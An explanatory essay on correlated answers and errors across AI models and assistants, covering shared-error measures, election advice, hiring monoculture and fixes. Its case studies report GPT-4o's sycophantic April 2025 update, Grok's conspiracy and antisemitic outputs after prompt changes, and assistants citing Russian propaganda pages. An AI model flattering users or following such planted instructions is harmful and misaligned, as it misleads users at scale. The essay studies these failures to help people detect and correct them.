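For a whole population, the useful figure is the share of lists in which each name appears. According to SparkToro, this share is also steadier than a brand's position in the list. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) applied this measure to 250 queries and found that for 204 of them, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. The three systems it tested agreed on the top brand for 57% of queries. If each had named its usual brands regardless of the query, they would have agreed on only 6%. That baseline is about as easy to beat as the random pairs in *Artificial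 Hivemind*, because even independent experts would consider the query and often agree on the best-known product.

### How often models are wrong together

When a question has a right answer, two accurate models will agree most of the time, and nobody should object to that. The useful measure is how often they are wrong together, beyond what their accuracies imply. If the errors were independent, the share of questions that both got wrong would be the product of their error rates:

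excess shared errors = share both get wrong − (error rate of A × error rate of B)

Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of questions. If both are in fact wrong on 8%, the excess is 6 percentage points, and asking the second model to check the first is much less useful than it would be with independent errors.

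A related measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied it to two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, which had 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choices. In the second, which had 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared mistakes can still fall, but the remaining mistakes are harder to catch by asking another model.

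Random choice is again a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. Differences in question difficulty cause the same problem for the formula above. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong and all the questions are equally hard, independent errors coincide on 4% of them. If half the questions are so easy that neither model fails, and each fails on 40% of the rest, the overlap doubles to 8%, even though their errors on any given question are still independent.

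In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two sets of results with a baseline that allows for difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank considerably, and some of it became slightly negative. Taken alone, this would suggest that the models were hardly more alike than independent ones.

However, the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If every model shares a misconception about a question, the question looks hard, and the shared error gets counted as difficulty in the baseline. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models, because those models got some of the "hard" questions right. A group of models can therefore look independent because they are all alike. Results from people who took the same test would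 give a separate estimate of difficulty, and seem worth collecting where they exist.

Shared errors also make it less useful to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote did worse partly because it included weaker models, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

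Shared errors also distort the measurements, because researchers often use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, since it accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes. An investigator who relies on these grades would miss many shared errors, and should have people check at least a sample.

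### Choosing what to count

Any of these scores could miss the problem with the symptom answers. Two answers that differ only in whether they mention seeing a doctor in the first line or the last will probably have a very high cosine similarity, but that difference is the only one that matters to a reader who puts off a visit. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity has meaning only in a context, so whoever measures it must first specify which differences count.

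For the symptom answers, the investigator could record whether each answer mentions a doctor only at the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is true of 90% of an assistant's answers and 40% of answers from pharmacists who worked separately. The chance that two people get the same placement is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% with the assistant and 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% with the pharmacists. The excess likeness is 30 percentage points, which a doctor could understand and argue with, unlike a gap in cosine similarity.

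Pharmacists may be the wrong comparison if most users would otherwise have asked a relative or read the first page of Google's results. The investigator can collect those answers too and report how far the assistant's count exceeds the count for each source. Repeating the count with other assistants also makes sense. If they put the doctor last just as often, people who switch will get the same advice in the same order.

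## Calculating when similar answers do harm

The assistant's symptom answers resembled each other far more than the pharmacists' did, but the resemblance may not have hurt anyone. To see when it could, suppose a million people ask an assistant for advice and each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. On average, 20,000 people get a wrong answer whether the errors are independent or all happen together, because the average of a total is always the sum of the separate averages.

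When a million people ask the same question, such as when a tax return is due, correlation between errors affects how far the number who get a wrong answer differs from 20,000. If errors are independent, about 2% of the people who ask each question get a wrong answer. If errors are fully shared, everyone gets a wrong answer to 2% of the questions and a right answer to the rest.

### The formula

Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and call the chance of a wrong answer p. The variance of one score is p(1−p), or 0.0196 here. The variance of the total is the sum of the variances of all n scores, plus a covariance for every pair of different answers. There are n(n−1) pairs, counting each in both orders. If the correlation between any two answers is ρ, each covariance is ρ·p(1−p), so

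variance = n·p(1−p) + n(n−1)·ρ·p(1−p) = n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically falls from its average.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that a second answer is wrong if the first one is | Average number of people misled | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20,000 | about 140 |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 20,000 | about 44,000 |
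| 1 | 100% | 20,000 | 140,000 |

Even very small correlations matter with this many people, because the formula multiplies ρ by nearly a million. A correlation of 0.001 would be very hard to detect in a few hundred answers, but it raises the standard deviation from 140 to about 4,400.

The formula gives the size of the variation but not its pattern. With a correlation of 0.1, it could be that nobody gets a wrong answer on five occasions out of six and about 118,000 people do on the other one. Or about 18,000 people could get a wrong answer on nearly every occasion, and the whole million on roughly one occasion in 500. These patterns call for very different precautions, so an investigator should report how the errors were spread across questions as well as ρ.

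Estimating ρ also requires choosing a baseline. Jo and colleagues found that allowing for question difficulty removed much of the apparent correlation between models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. The choice of baseline matters for deciding whether the assistant is at fault, since human advisers also tend to fail together on hard questions. It doesn't affect the damage on a given day, which is the same whether a million people got a wrong answer because the question was hard or because the model had a quirk.

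If the total harm is the sum of the harms to each reader, correlation between answers doesn't change the expected total. Suppose each wrong answer costs its reader $100. The average total loss is $2 million at every value of ρ, and the only way to reduce it is to make fewer or cheaper mistakes. The harm from the symptom answers and the tenants' answers mostly adds up this way. Careless pharmacists whose advice delayed just as many doctor's visits would do as much harm on average, even if no two of them gave the same advice.

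### When damage grows faster than the number of errors

Suppose instead that the million people ask whether their bank is safe, and that everyone who gets a wrong answer tries to withdraw their savings. The bank can pay 50,000 people at once. If errors are independent, the number who try will almost never pass 21,000, so the bank survives. If they are fully shared, there is a 2% chance that all million try and the bank fails. At a correlation of 0.1, the bank fails one time in six under the first pattern above and about one time in 500 under the second.

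The formula gives the average damage exactly if damage grows with the square of the number misled, because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The average damage is then 5.9 times as high as with independent errors if the correlation is 0.1, and 50 times as high if it is 1.

Credit markets offer a historical parallel. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' converging methods of credit assessment "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". When lenders misjudge the same borrowers in the same way, they lose money at the same time, and each lender's trouble makes the others' worse. Similar methods can also do harm when nobody makes an error. Jo and colleagues note that firms that separately adopt similar pricing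 algorithms may end up keeping prices high.

Markets can also discourage people from making the same choice. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that only one company can patent a given compound, so companies using the same drug-discovery algorithm have a reason to avoid its top suggestion. But people have this incentive only if they know that others received the same advice and would lose by following it too. Someone worried about their bank gains by withdrawing before everyone else, so knowing that a million people got the same answer would make them withdraw sooner.

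These examples suggest that the first questions to check are those where people's actions affect one another, such as whether to withdraw money, sell a share or stock up on fuel. None of the examples measures how assistants affect markets.

### When safety depends on independent judgement

A second opinion protects people only if the second adviser tends to make different mistakes. Suppose each of the million people asks two assistants and is misled only if both are wrong. If the errors are independent, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of them are misled, or 400 people. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, 2,360 people are misled, and if the assistants always fail together, 20,000 are. Correlation raises the average harm here, even though each person's loss is separate, because the two error probabilities multiply only when the errors are independent. Passwords depend on independence in a similar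 way, so the ones Claude repeated were unsafe even though each looked strong.

Asking the same assistant again may not help either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the data. Retraining on the same data can remove only the first kind. The same seems to apply to chat answers. If the assistant got a date wrong by chance, a second try may correct it, but if its sources contain the wrong date, it will probably repeat the mistake.

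Elections rely on voters making mistakes independently, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a million people use an assistant before a contest between two candidates, and bad advice leads 20,000 of them to vote for the one they agree with less. These mistakes typically change the margin by about 280 votes if they are independent and equally likely to favour either candidate, but by 40,000 if they all favour the same one.

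A related result, the Condorcet jury theorem, shows how much independence can improve a majority's accuracy. If a million voters each have a 51% chance of picking the better of two policies, and their errors are independent, the majority is practically certain to be right. If they all follow an assistant that is right 98% of the time, the majority is wrong 2% of the time. Real voters share newspapers, parties and prejudices, so their errors aren't independent, and the true advantage of voting without the assistant is smaller.

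Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority compared voting advice from four chatbots with that of two established online voting tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that in more than 56% of cases the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, and reports that the chatbots directed voters with any right-wing or left-wing preference to these two parties.

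The 56% alone doesn't prove much, because two large parties might deserve many of the recommendations. Stronger evidence is that the chatbots hardly ever suggested some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), even to voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025). The CDA was a major party that was narrowing the PVV's lead in the polls shortly before the vote (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

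TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority attributed the problem to how chatbots work and didn't think anybody had biased them deliberately. The authority tested the chatbots' advice but not how people voted, so its results don't show that chatbots changed the outcome. The liberal party D66, which the chatbots also rarely suggested, later won the most votes.

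A later German study found both a benefit and a distortion. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Each person had given their position on taxes, immigration and climate change from 1 to 11, and rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for. They compared its advice with a simple formula based on experts' ratings of the parties:

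mismatch = Σ importance × |voter's position − party's position|

The formula picks the party with the smallest mismatch. Gemini picked the same party for just under 70% of voters. For just over half of the sample, Gemini's choice was a closer match than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was a worse match. The benefit was largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education, who seldom use ordinary voting tools.

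But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters. The formula picked it for 19%, and about 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, and the formula to 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people for whom the formula picked another party on the right. If a million voters asked Gemini for advice, it would recommend the AfD to about 100,000 more of them than the formula would.

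The benefit comes partly from the study's design, because people vote for many reasons, and almost any method that considers only three issues will do better on those three than their actual votes did. The formula is also an imperfect standard, since Gemini may have understood some parties' positions differently from the experts. Atkinson and Saproza tested only one model and gave it voters in batches of twenty, so its advice in a private conversation could differ.

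Better evidence about the parties might reduce the distortion. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models short passages on what German and Dutch parties stood for and asked about the parties' positions. On a combined score for accuracy, impartiality and suitable confidence, the models averaged 97% for Germany when the passages were clear, but 80% when the passages contradicted each other. The models' behaviour also changed with the party's name and the language of the answer. They seem to have relied on existing associations with each party, which would skew the advice to many voters in the same direction.

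Voters may catch errors about how to vote more easily if they ask a second chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's account of a test of seven chatbots in October 2026. Of their answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude got about one in three voting questions wrong, and ChatGPT about one in ten. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 3% of questions.

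### When the same people lose everywhere

Suppose the million people are qualified job applicants, each applies to five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 2% of them. The total is 100,000 wrong rejections, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, about 96,000 people get at least one wrong rejection, but nearly all of them pass at the other four employers. The chance that even one person in the million is rejected by all five is about 0.3%. If the employers use the same software and it makes the same errors each time, all 100,000 rejections fall on 20,000 people, each rejected by all five employers.

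This is an extreme case of what *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls outcome homogenisation. The researchers measure it by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent. Cohen and colleagues say the study supports the idea that systems built from shared components tend to fail the same people.

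Hedden and Raghavan retell a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Kyle Behm kept failing to get jobs and eventually learned that all the employers used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have lowered his score because of a mental health condition.

This can happen even if the employers buy different software. Cohen and colleagues describe a small group of qualified people who are missing from a dataset. Every model trained on that data may reject them, because nothing in it shows that they are qualified. The models could still be highly accurate overall, and training more models on the same data wouldn't help.

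### How better advice can lower total welfare

The examples so far compare shared and independent advice of equal quality. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked what happens when the shared advice is better. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use either its own human assessor, who ranks the candidates independently of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

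Suppose there are three candidates, who would be worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hired them. Each assessor ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In one of the two standard models of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's average gain is as follows:

| | Other firm uses its own assessor | Other firm uses the algorithm |
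|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own assessor | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

(The dollar values and accuracies are invented. Each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely for an assessor and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm.)

Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. If the other firm uses an assessor, switching to the algorithm raises the gain from $62,100 to $63,800. If the other firm uses the algorithm, switching raises the gain from $61,400 to $61,800. So both firms adopt the algorithm and gain $61,800 each, which is $300 less than if both had kept their assessors.

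The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the list the first firm used. If that list ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, which happens 12.7% of the time. When the firms use separate assessors, the second assessor may recognise someone the first missed, and the best candidate goes unhired only 11.6% of the time.

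Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the human assessors are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the runner-up on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since a rival with a better ranking takes better people.

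The loss in this example is about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another example and only about 0.2% in one with three firms. The conditions fail in some plausible cases. In one common model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking has no effect, and in an example with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

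Robert Kleinberg (not Jon, the earlier author), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. When every firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is, on average, at least half of what the best combination of sources would achieve. Each candidate a firm would hire in the best outcome has, in the actual outcome, either been hired by an earlier firm or is still available when that firm's turn comes. If the candidates already hired account for at least half of the best outcome's value, the actual total is at least half as large. Otherwise, the candidates still available account for at least half. Firms could reach that value by changing their source of advice, so if none of them wants to change, they must already be doing at least that well.

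This guarantee holds only if every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It weakens as the sources become more biased, and with extreme bias the loss has no limit.

When one firm hires someone, it leaves fewer candidates for the next, but most questions to an assistant don't create this kind of competition. The model applies if a million people ask where to camp on a holiday weekend, because the recommended site fills up, but not if they ask about a symptom, because one person's visit to the doctor usually doesn't reduce the care available to others.

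### Testing the defence of monoculture

In a monoculture, many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. Hedden and Raghavan argue that most objections to monoculture fail.

They answer the complaint about repeated rejection by saying that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If five employers have a fixed number of vacancies, the same number of applicants go without work whether the employers use one algorithm or five. This is correct, so the 20,000 rejected applicants above don't represent 20,000 extra unemployed people, because somebody else fills those jobs. But some of the people who fill them will be less qualified, and the rejected applicants lose the usual remedy for an unfair decision, which is to apply somewhere else.

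They also doubt that monoculture would exclude the same people year after year, because a good algorithm responds to new qualifications and experience. Using several algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people miss out each year. If one firm ranks three applicants A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job, and B still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. This shows that variety can fail to help, but not that it usually fails.

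The effect on whole groups depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm put some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm would certainly shut a group out, while separate ones might not. If none did, a shared algorithm could never shut out an entire group, but separate ones still could through an unlucky combination of choices.

Much of this defence depends on a fixed number of vacancies, as Hedden and Raghavan partly acknowledge. They contrast jobs with film awards. Every awards show could honour the same actor, so if all the juries used one ranking, fewer actors would win anything. Chat answers are more like awards than jobs. Any number of people can get the same wrong deadline, and a person who gets it doesn't free up a correct one for somebody else. The reply about exclusion therefore doesn't apply to most of what assistants do.

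They next argue that monoculture can copy the benefits of variety by combining many algorithms into one. They simulated firms choosing from 1,000 candidates and compared a single noisy algorithm, separate algorithms for each firm, and one shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. The averaged algorithm produced the best hires, followed closely by the separate algorithms, and the single noisy algorithm did worst.

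Averaging worked so well in the simulation because the separate algorithms had independent errors. Language models share many of their errors, and the majority vote of 15 models on Colombian law was less accurate than the best model alone. Hedden and Raghavan accept that independence is unrealistic, but argue that this weakens the critics' case, because a switch to monoculture loses less than the theory suggests if the alternatives to a shared algorithm would also make similar mistakes. That seems right, and is a good reason to measure the alternatives instead of assuming that they are independent. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that combining many sources could be too expensive in practice.

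Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration, meaning trying options that might be better than the current favourite, most compelling. For example, one of two treatments for back pain may be slightly better, but everyone takes whichever has worked best so far. If the better one has an unlucky start, nobody tries it again. If people are split into several groups that don't share results, a group without that bad luck can discover the better treatment. They prove that, over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to end up wrong about which option is best.

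Hedden and Raghavan's own theorem counts against monoculture in the setting closest to an assistant, where any number of people can choose the same option. If assistants name the same five brands of cordless drill in every list, a better sixth brand could stay unknown. Hedden and Raghavan reply that big platforms deliberately test less popular options, and that users who ignore the advice do some of the exploring for everyone else. Both could help, but a company would have to check that its assistant varies its suggestions or that enough people ignore them.

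They also rely on competition. A firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks gains an advantage, so it has a reason to pay for independent information. Individual users rarely have such a reason. A voter would have to run thousands of tests to discover that a chatbot recommends the AfD too often, and would gain almost nothing personally from knowing it.

### The benefits of uniformity

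Similar answers have advantages that a count of shared errors leaves out. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when all decisions come from one algorithm, because investigators can trace the results to a single ranking. With many algorithms, the results also depend on the order in which firms hire and on how the rankings interact. A shared ranking can also be fairer to poorer applicants, because it reduces the advantage of people who can afford to apply to more firms. When firms make offers at the same time, anyone who gets one offer gets them all and can take the job they like best.

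For assistants, the greatest benefit is probably that a company can correct a shared error everywhere at once. Suppose all million people would get the same answer, which again has a 2% chance of being wrong, but the company notices any mistake after 1,000 people have asked and fixes it immediately. The average number of people misled falls from 20,000 to 20. If the company notices only after 500,000 have asked, the average is 10,000. With independent errors, the company has no shared mistake to fix, so the average stays at 20,000.

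Correlation can therefore reduce expected harm as well as increase it, depending on how soon somebody notices the error. But shared errors can be harder for users to notice. If a million people get different advice from their doctors and relatives, some will compare answers and find that they disagree, whereas if they all get the same wrong answer from an assistant, comparing will only make them more confident in it. Central control also carries a risk, since a faulty update can spoil everyone's answers as quickly as a good one improves them.

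## Finding the shared cause and correcting it

A company can fix a shared error for everyone at once only if it knows where the error comes from. Suppose investigators find that an assistant advises seeing a doctor only in the last line of 90% of its symptom answers. The model may have learned that order early in its training, or only in its latest update. The system prompt may tell it to answer the question before adding any caveats. Or the assistant may often cite a popular health website that puts its advice in that order.

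To tell these apart, investigators can change one thing at a time and ask the same questions again.

| What they change | Likely source if the doctor moves up | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the previous version of the model | The update | Withdraw it and release the next one in stages |
| Remove the system prompt | An instruction in the prompt | Review and publish changes to the prompt |
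| Turn off web search | The pages the assistant finds | Drop or demote those pages |
| All of these, without effect | Earlier training | Train on more varied preferences, or prompt for different answers |

The company can run all of these tests. Outsiders can run some of them through the API, but the API may differ from the app in other ways. Causes can also overlap. If the prompt and the health website both put the doctor last, removing only one may change nothing, so it's worth also testing with both removed.

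### Likeness that comes from training

Companies usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests with good answers, and preference training then rewards it for answers people prefer. Researchers have often blamed these stages for making answers alike. The climate study by Peter and colleagues, among others, found that finished assistants give less varied answers than base models. But comparing only the base model with the finished assistant can't show which stage reduced the variety.

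Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the training stages separately, using four open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. They asked every copy 100 open-ended questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, 50 times each. After instruction tuning, the average similarity of the answers was already above 0.7 for most questions. Preference training and a final stage raised it only modestly. A score above 0.7 isn't strong evidence that the answers share the same ideas, because answers with different ideas scored about as high in the reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues.

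Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors are more informative because the researchers counted ideas. They tuned a base model from Meta's Llama family on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the tuned model still wrote about a river in 48% of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this pattern. When the single example used the comparison the model already tended to produce, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic.

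The researchers also tested base models without such tuning. When they gave Llama the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it produced anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it produced a river 87% of the time. Two other base models produced a thief 85% and 76% of the time. So these models already tended towards particular metaphors before anyone trained them as assistants, and later training seems mostly to bring out and strengthen those tendencies.

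Preference training may still be partly to blame, because Fortier and colleagues studied metaphors on five topics, mostly with small models, and an average similarity score could hide the loss of a particular topic. But their results suggest that adding a few unusual examples to the instruction data will have little effect.

A more promising correction is to change the preference data. Companies collect this data by showing people several answers and recording which one they choose, so if all the answers are alike, nobody can choose anything different. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith and others would want a secular one, but a model that only writes secular answers can't learn this from their choices.

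Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four answers apiece and picked a favourite. The researchers had edited three of the four answers to express different values, contrasting either tradition and religion with secular reasoning or economic and physical security with self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range that the models covered. A language model scored the answers, and its scores matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

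Next, the researchers looked for a way to get more varied answers to choose from. When a model wrote four answers separately, at least one was traditional in 15% of cases, and at least one emphasised security in 30%. When they asked for all four at once and told the model to make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Other models learned a wider range of preferences from sets made this way with a single model than from sets drawn from 21 models. The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

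The dataset lets a company learn what different people want, but the company still has to decide how to use that information. If it averages everyone's choices into one default, all users will still get the same answer as each other. If it fits each answer to the user's values, it risks sycophancy.

Prompting for variety takes fewer resources, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company can do it inside the product without any effort from users, although it may not produce many new ideas.

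### When more variety would make answers worse

If people put off visits because answers about symptoms leave the advice to see a doctor until last, the company should put that advice first for everyone. More variety in the answers wouldn't fix this. Passwords do need variety, but the assistant should get it by running a random number generator, not from a more creative prompt.

On questions of fact, varying the answers can do direct harm. Suppose an assistant gives the right tax deadline 98% of the time, and the company lowers this to 95% by making its answers more random. If a million people ask, the average number misled rises from 20,000 to 50,000. Their errors may be less correlated, but that does little to help them, because each person pays their own fine.

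Some of the variety in base models' answers is also worthless. Fortier and colleagues cite a study by Shypula and others in which preference-trained models could beat base models on diversity once answer quality was taken into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model suggests 20 ways to cut a heating bill, of which five would work, and an assistant suggests eight, of which six would work. The assistant gives fewer suggestions overall but one more that works. An investigator should therefore have experts mark the acceptable answers first and measure variety among those.

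Variety is most valuable when several answers are about equally good and people get in each other's way by choosing the same one. An assistant that spreads holiday campers over ten decent sites will serve them better than one that sends them all to the best one.

### A model update: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

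The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. In this kind of training, software scores the model's answers with several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

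OpenAI did test the combined version. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and released the model because of the users' reactions. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor check because it measured whether people liked the answers, which the new training signal already rewarded. A flattering model would do well in both training and the trial.

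OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI did not say how many of them got the flattering version. The number must be lower than 500 million, since not everyone used ChatGPT during those few days, but it was probably at least tens of millions.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt helped even though the fault came from training, so investigators shouldn't conclude that a prompt caused a problem just because changing it helps.

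OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to try some models on volunteers first. It also said it would announce even subtle updates.

These promises would be most useful with a staged release. The company gives the new version to a random 1% of users, compares their conversations with everyone else's, and expands to 10% and then to everybody only if nothing has got worse. If it has 500 million users, a fault it catches at the first stage would reach at most five million of them.

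The comparison has to measure how the model affects people as well as whether they like it. The company could, for example, count how often the model endorses a plan that reviewers consider reckless. If the old version does this in 5% of relevant conversations and the new one in 7%, about 2,200 conversations from each version would give a good chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's trial was probably large enough, but it didn't track sycophancy. Staging is less useful against harm that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on the assistant, because few companies would hold back an update for that long.

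### A system prompt: Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service, as Newsday (2025) reported. In a statement that appears in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy Theory*, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated company policy.

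Outsiders had worked out much of this already. CNBC got the same kind of reply from several accounts, according to CNBC Africa, so the cause couldn't be one user's history. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about white farmers. Golbeck told the Associated Press that chatbots' answers usually vary, but these kept making nearly identical points, so someone had probably hard-coded them. The range of questions that drew these answers also pointed to the prompt, because a slant from training would show mainly on related subjects, whereas an instruction in the prompt comes with every question.

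xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. This wasn't the first such change. In February, Grok had received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and an xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without asking anyone.

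Less than two months after the May failure, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI had updated code that feeds into the bot, and the update brought back old instructions, which were live for 16 hours.

xAI found the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing the result. One line told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, according to xAI, they led Grok to go along with hateful posts already in a thread when it should have refused.

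The promise to publish prompts didn't help much here. Willison, an independent AI researcher, noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. Willison had earlier blamed a different line, which was in the published version. Outsiders who rely on an incomplete record can therefore blame the wrong cause. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live. In a case like July's, the published text would be useful only if it included everything the model receives, whichever piece of code adds it.

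Willison quotes Ian Bicking, a developer who doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation, since a small change to the prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. His objection is fair. xAI's tests can show that Grok behaved better without those lines, but a model with firmer training might have behaved well with them.

In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), American lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May. Effective checks can be simple. A second person can approve each change, and software can test the new version with a few dozen ordinary questions before its public release. Questions about baseball would have exposed the May prompt within minutes. To catch the July failure, xAI would have had to test Grok on threads that already contained hateful posts, and to run those tests after any change to the surrounding code, not only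 after changes to the prompt.

### Web pages that many answers share

Grok's July failure also caused a later one. When people asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about MechaHitler. xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

Propagandists can supply bad sources on purpose. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found around 130 disinformation sources among the pages that several assistants cited on Russia and Ukraine. Roughly 75% of them had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. These counts don't measure how many people got a false answer, because an assistant may cite a page to refute it. Fact-checkers made up 16% to 35% of the same assistants' citations. Perplexity cited far fewer unreliable pages than the other assistants, so companies evidently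 have some control over how often their assistants cite such pages.

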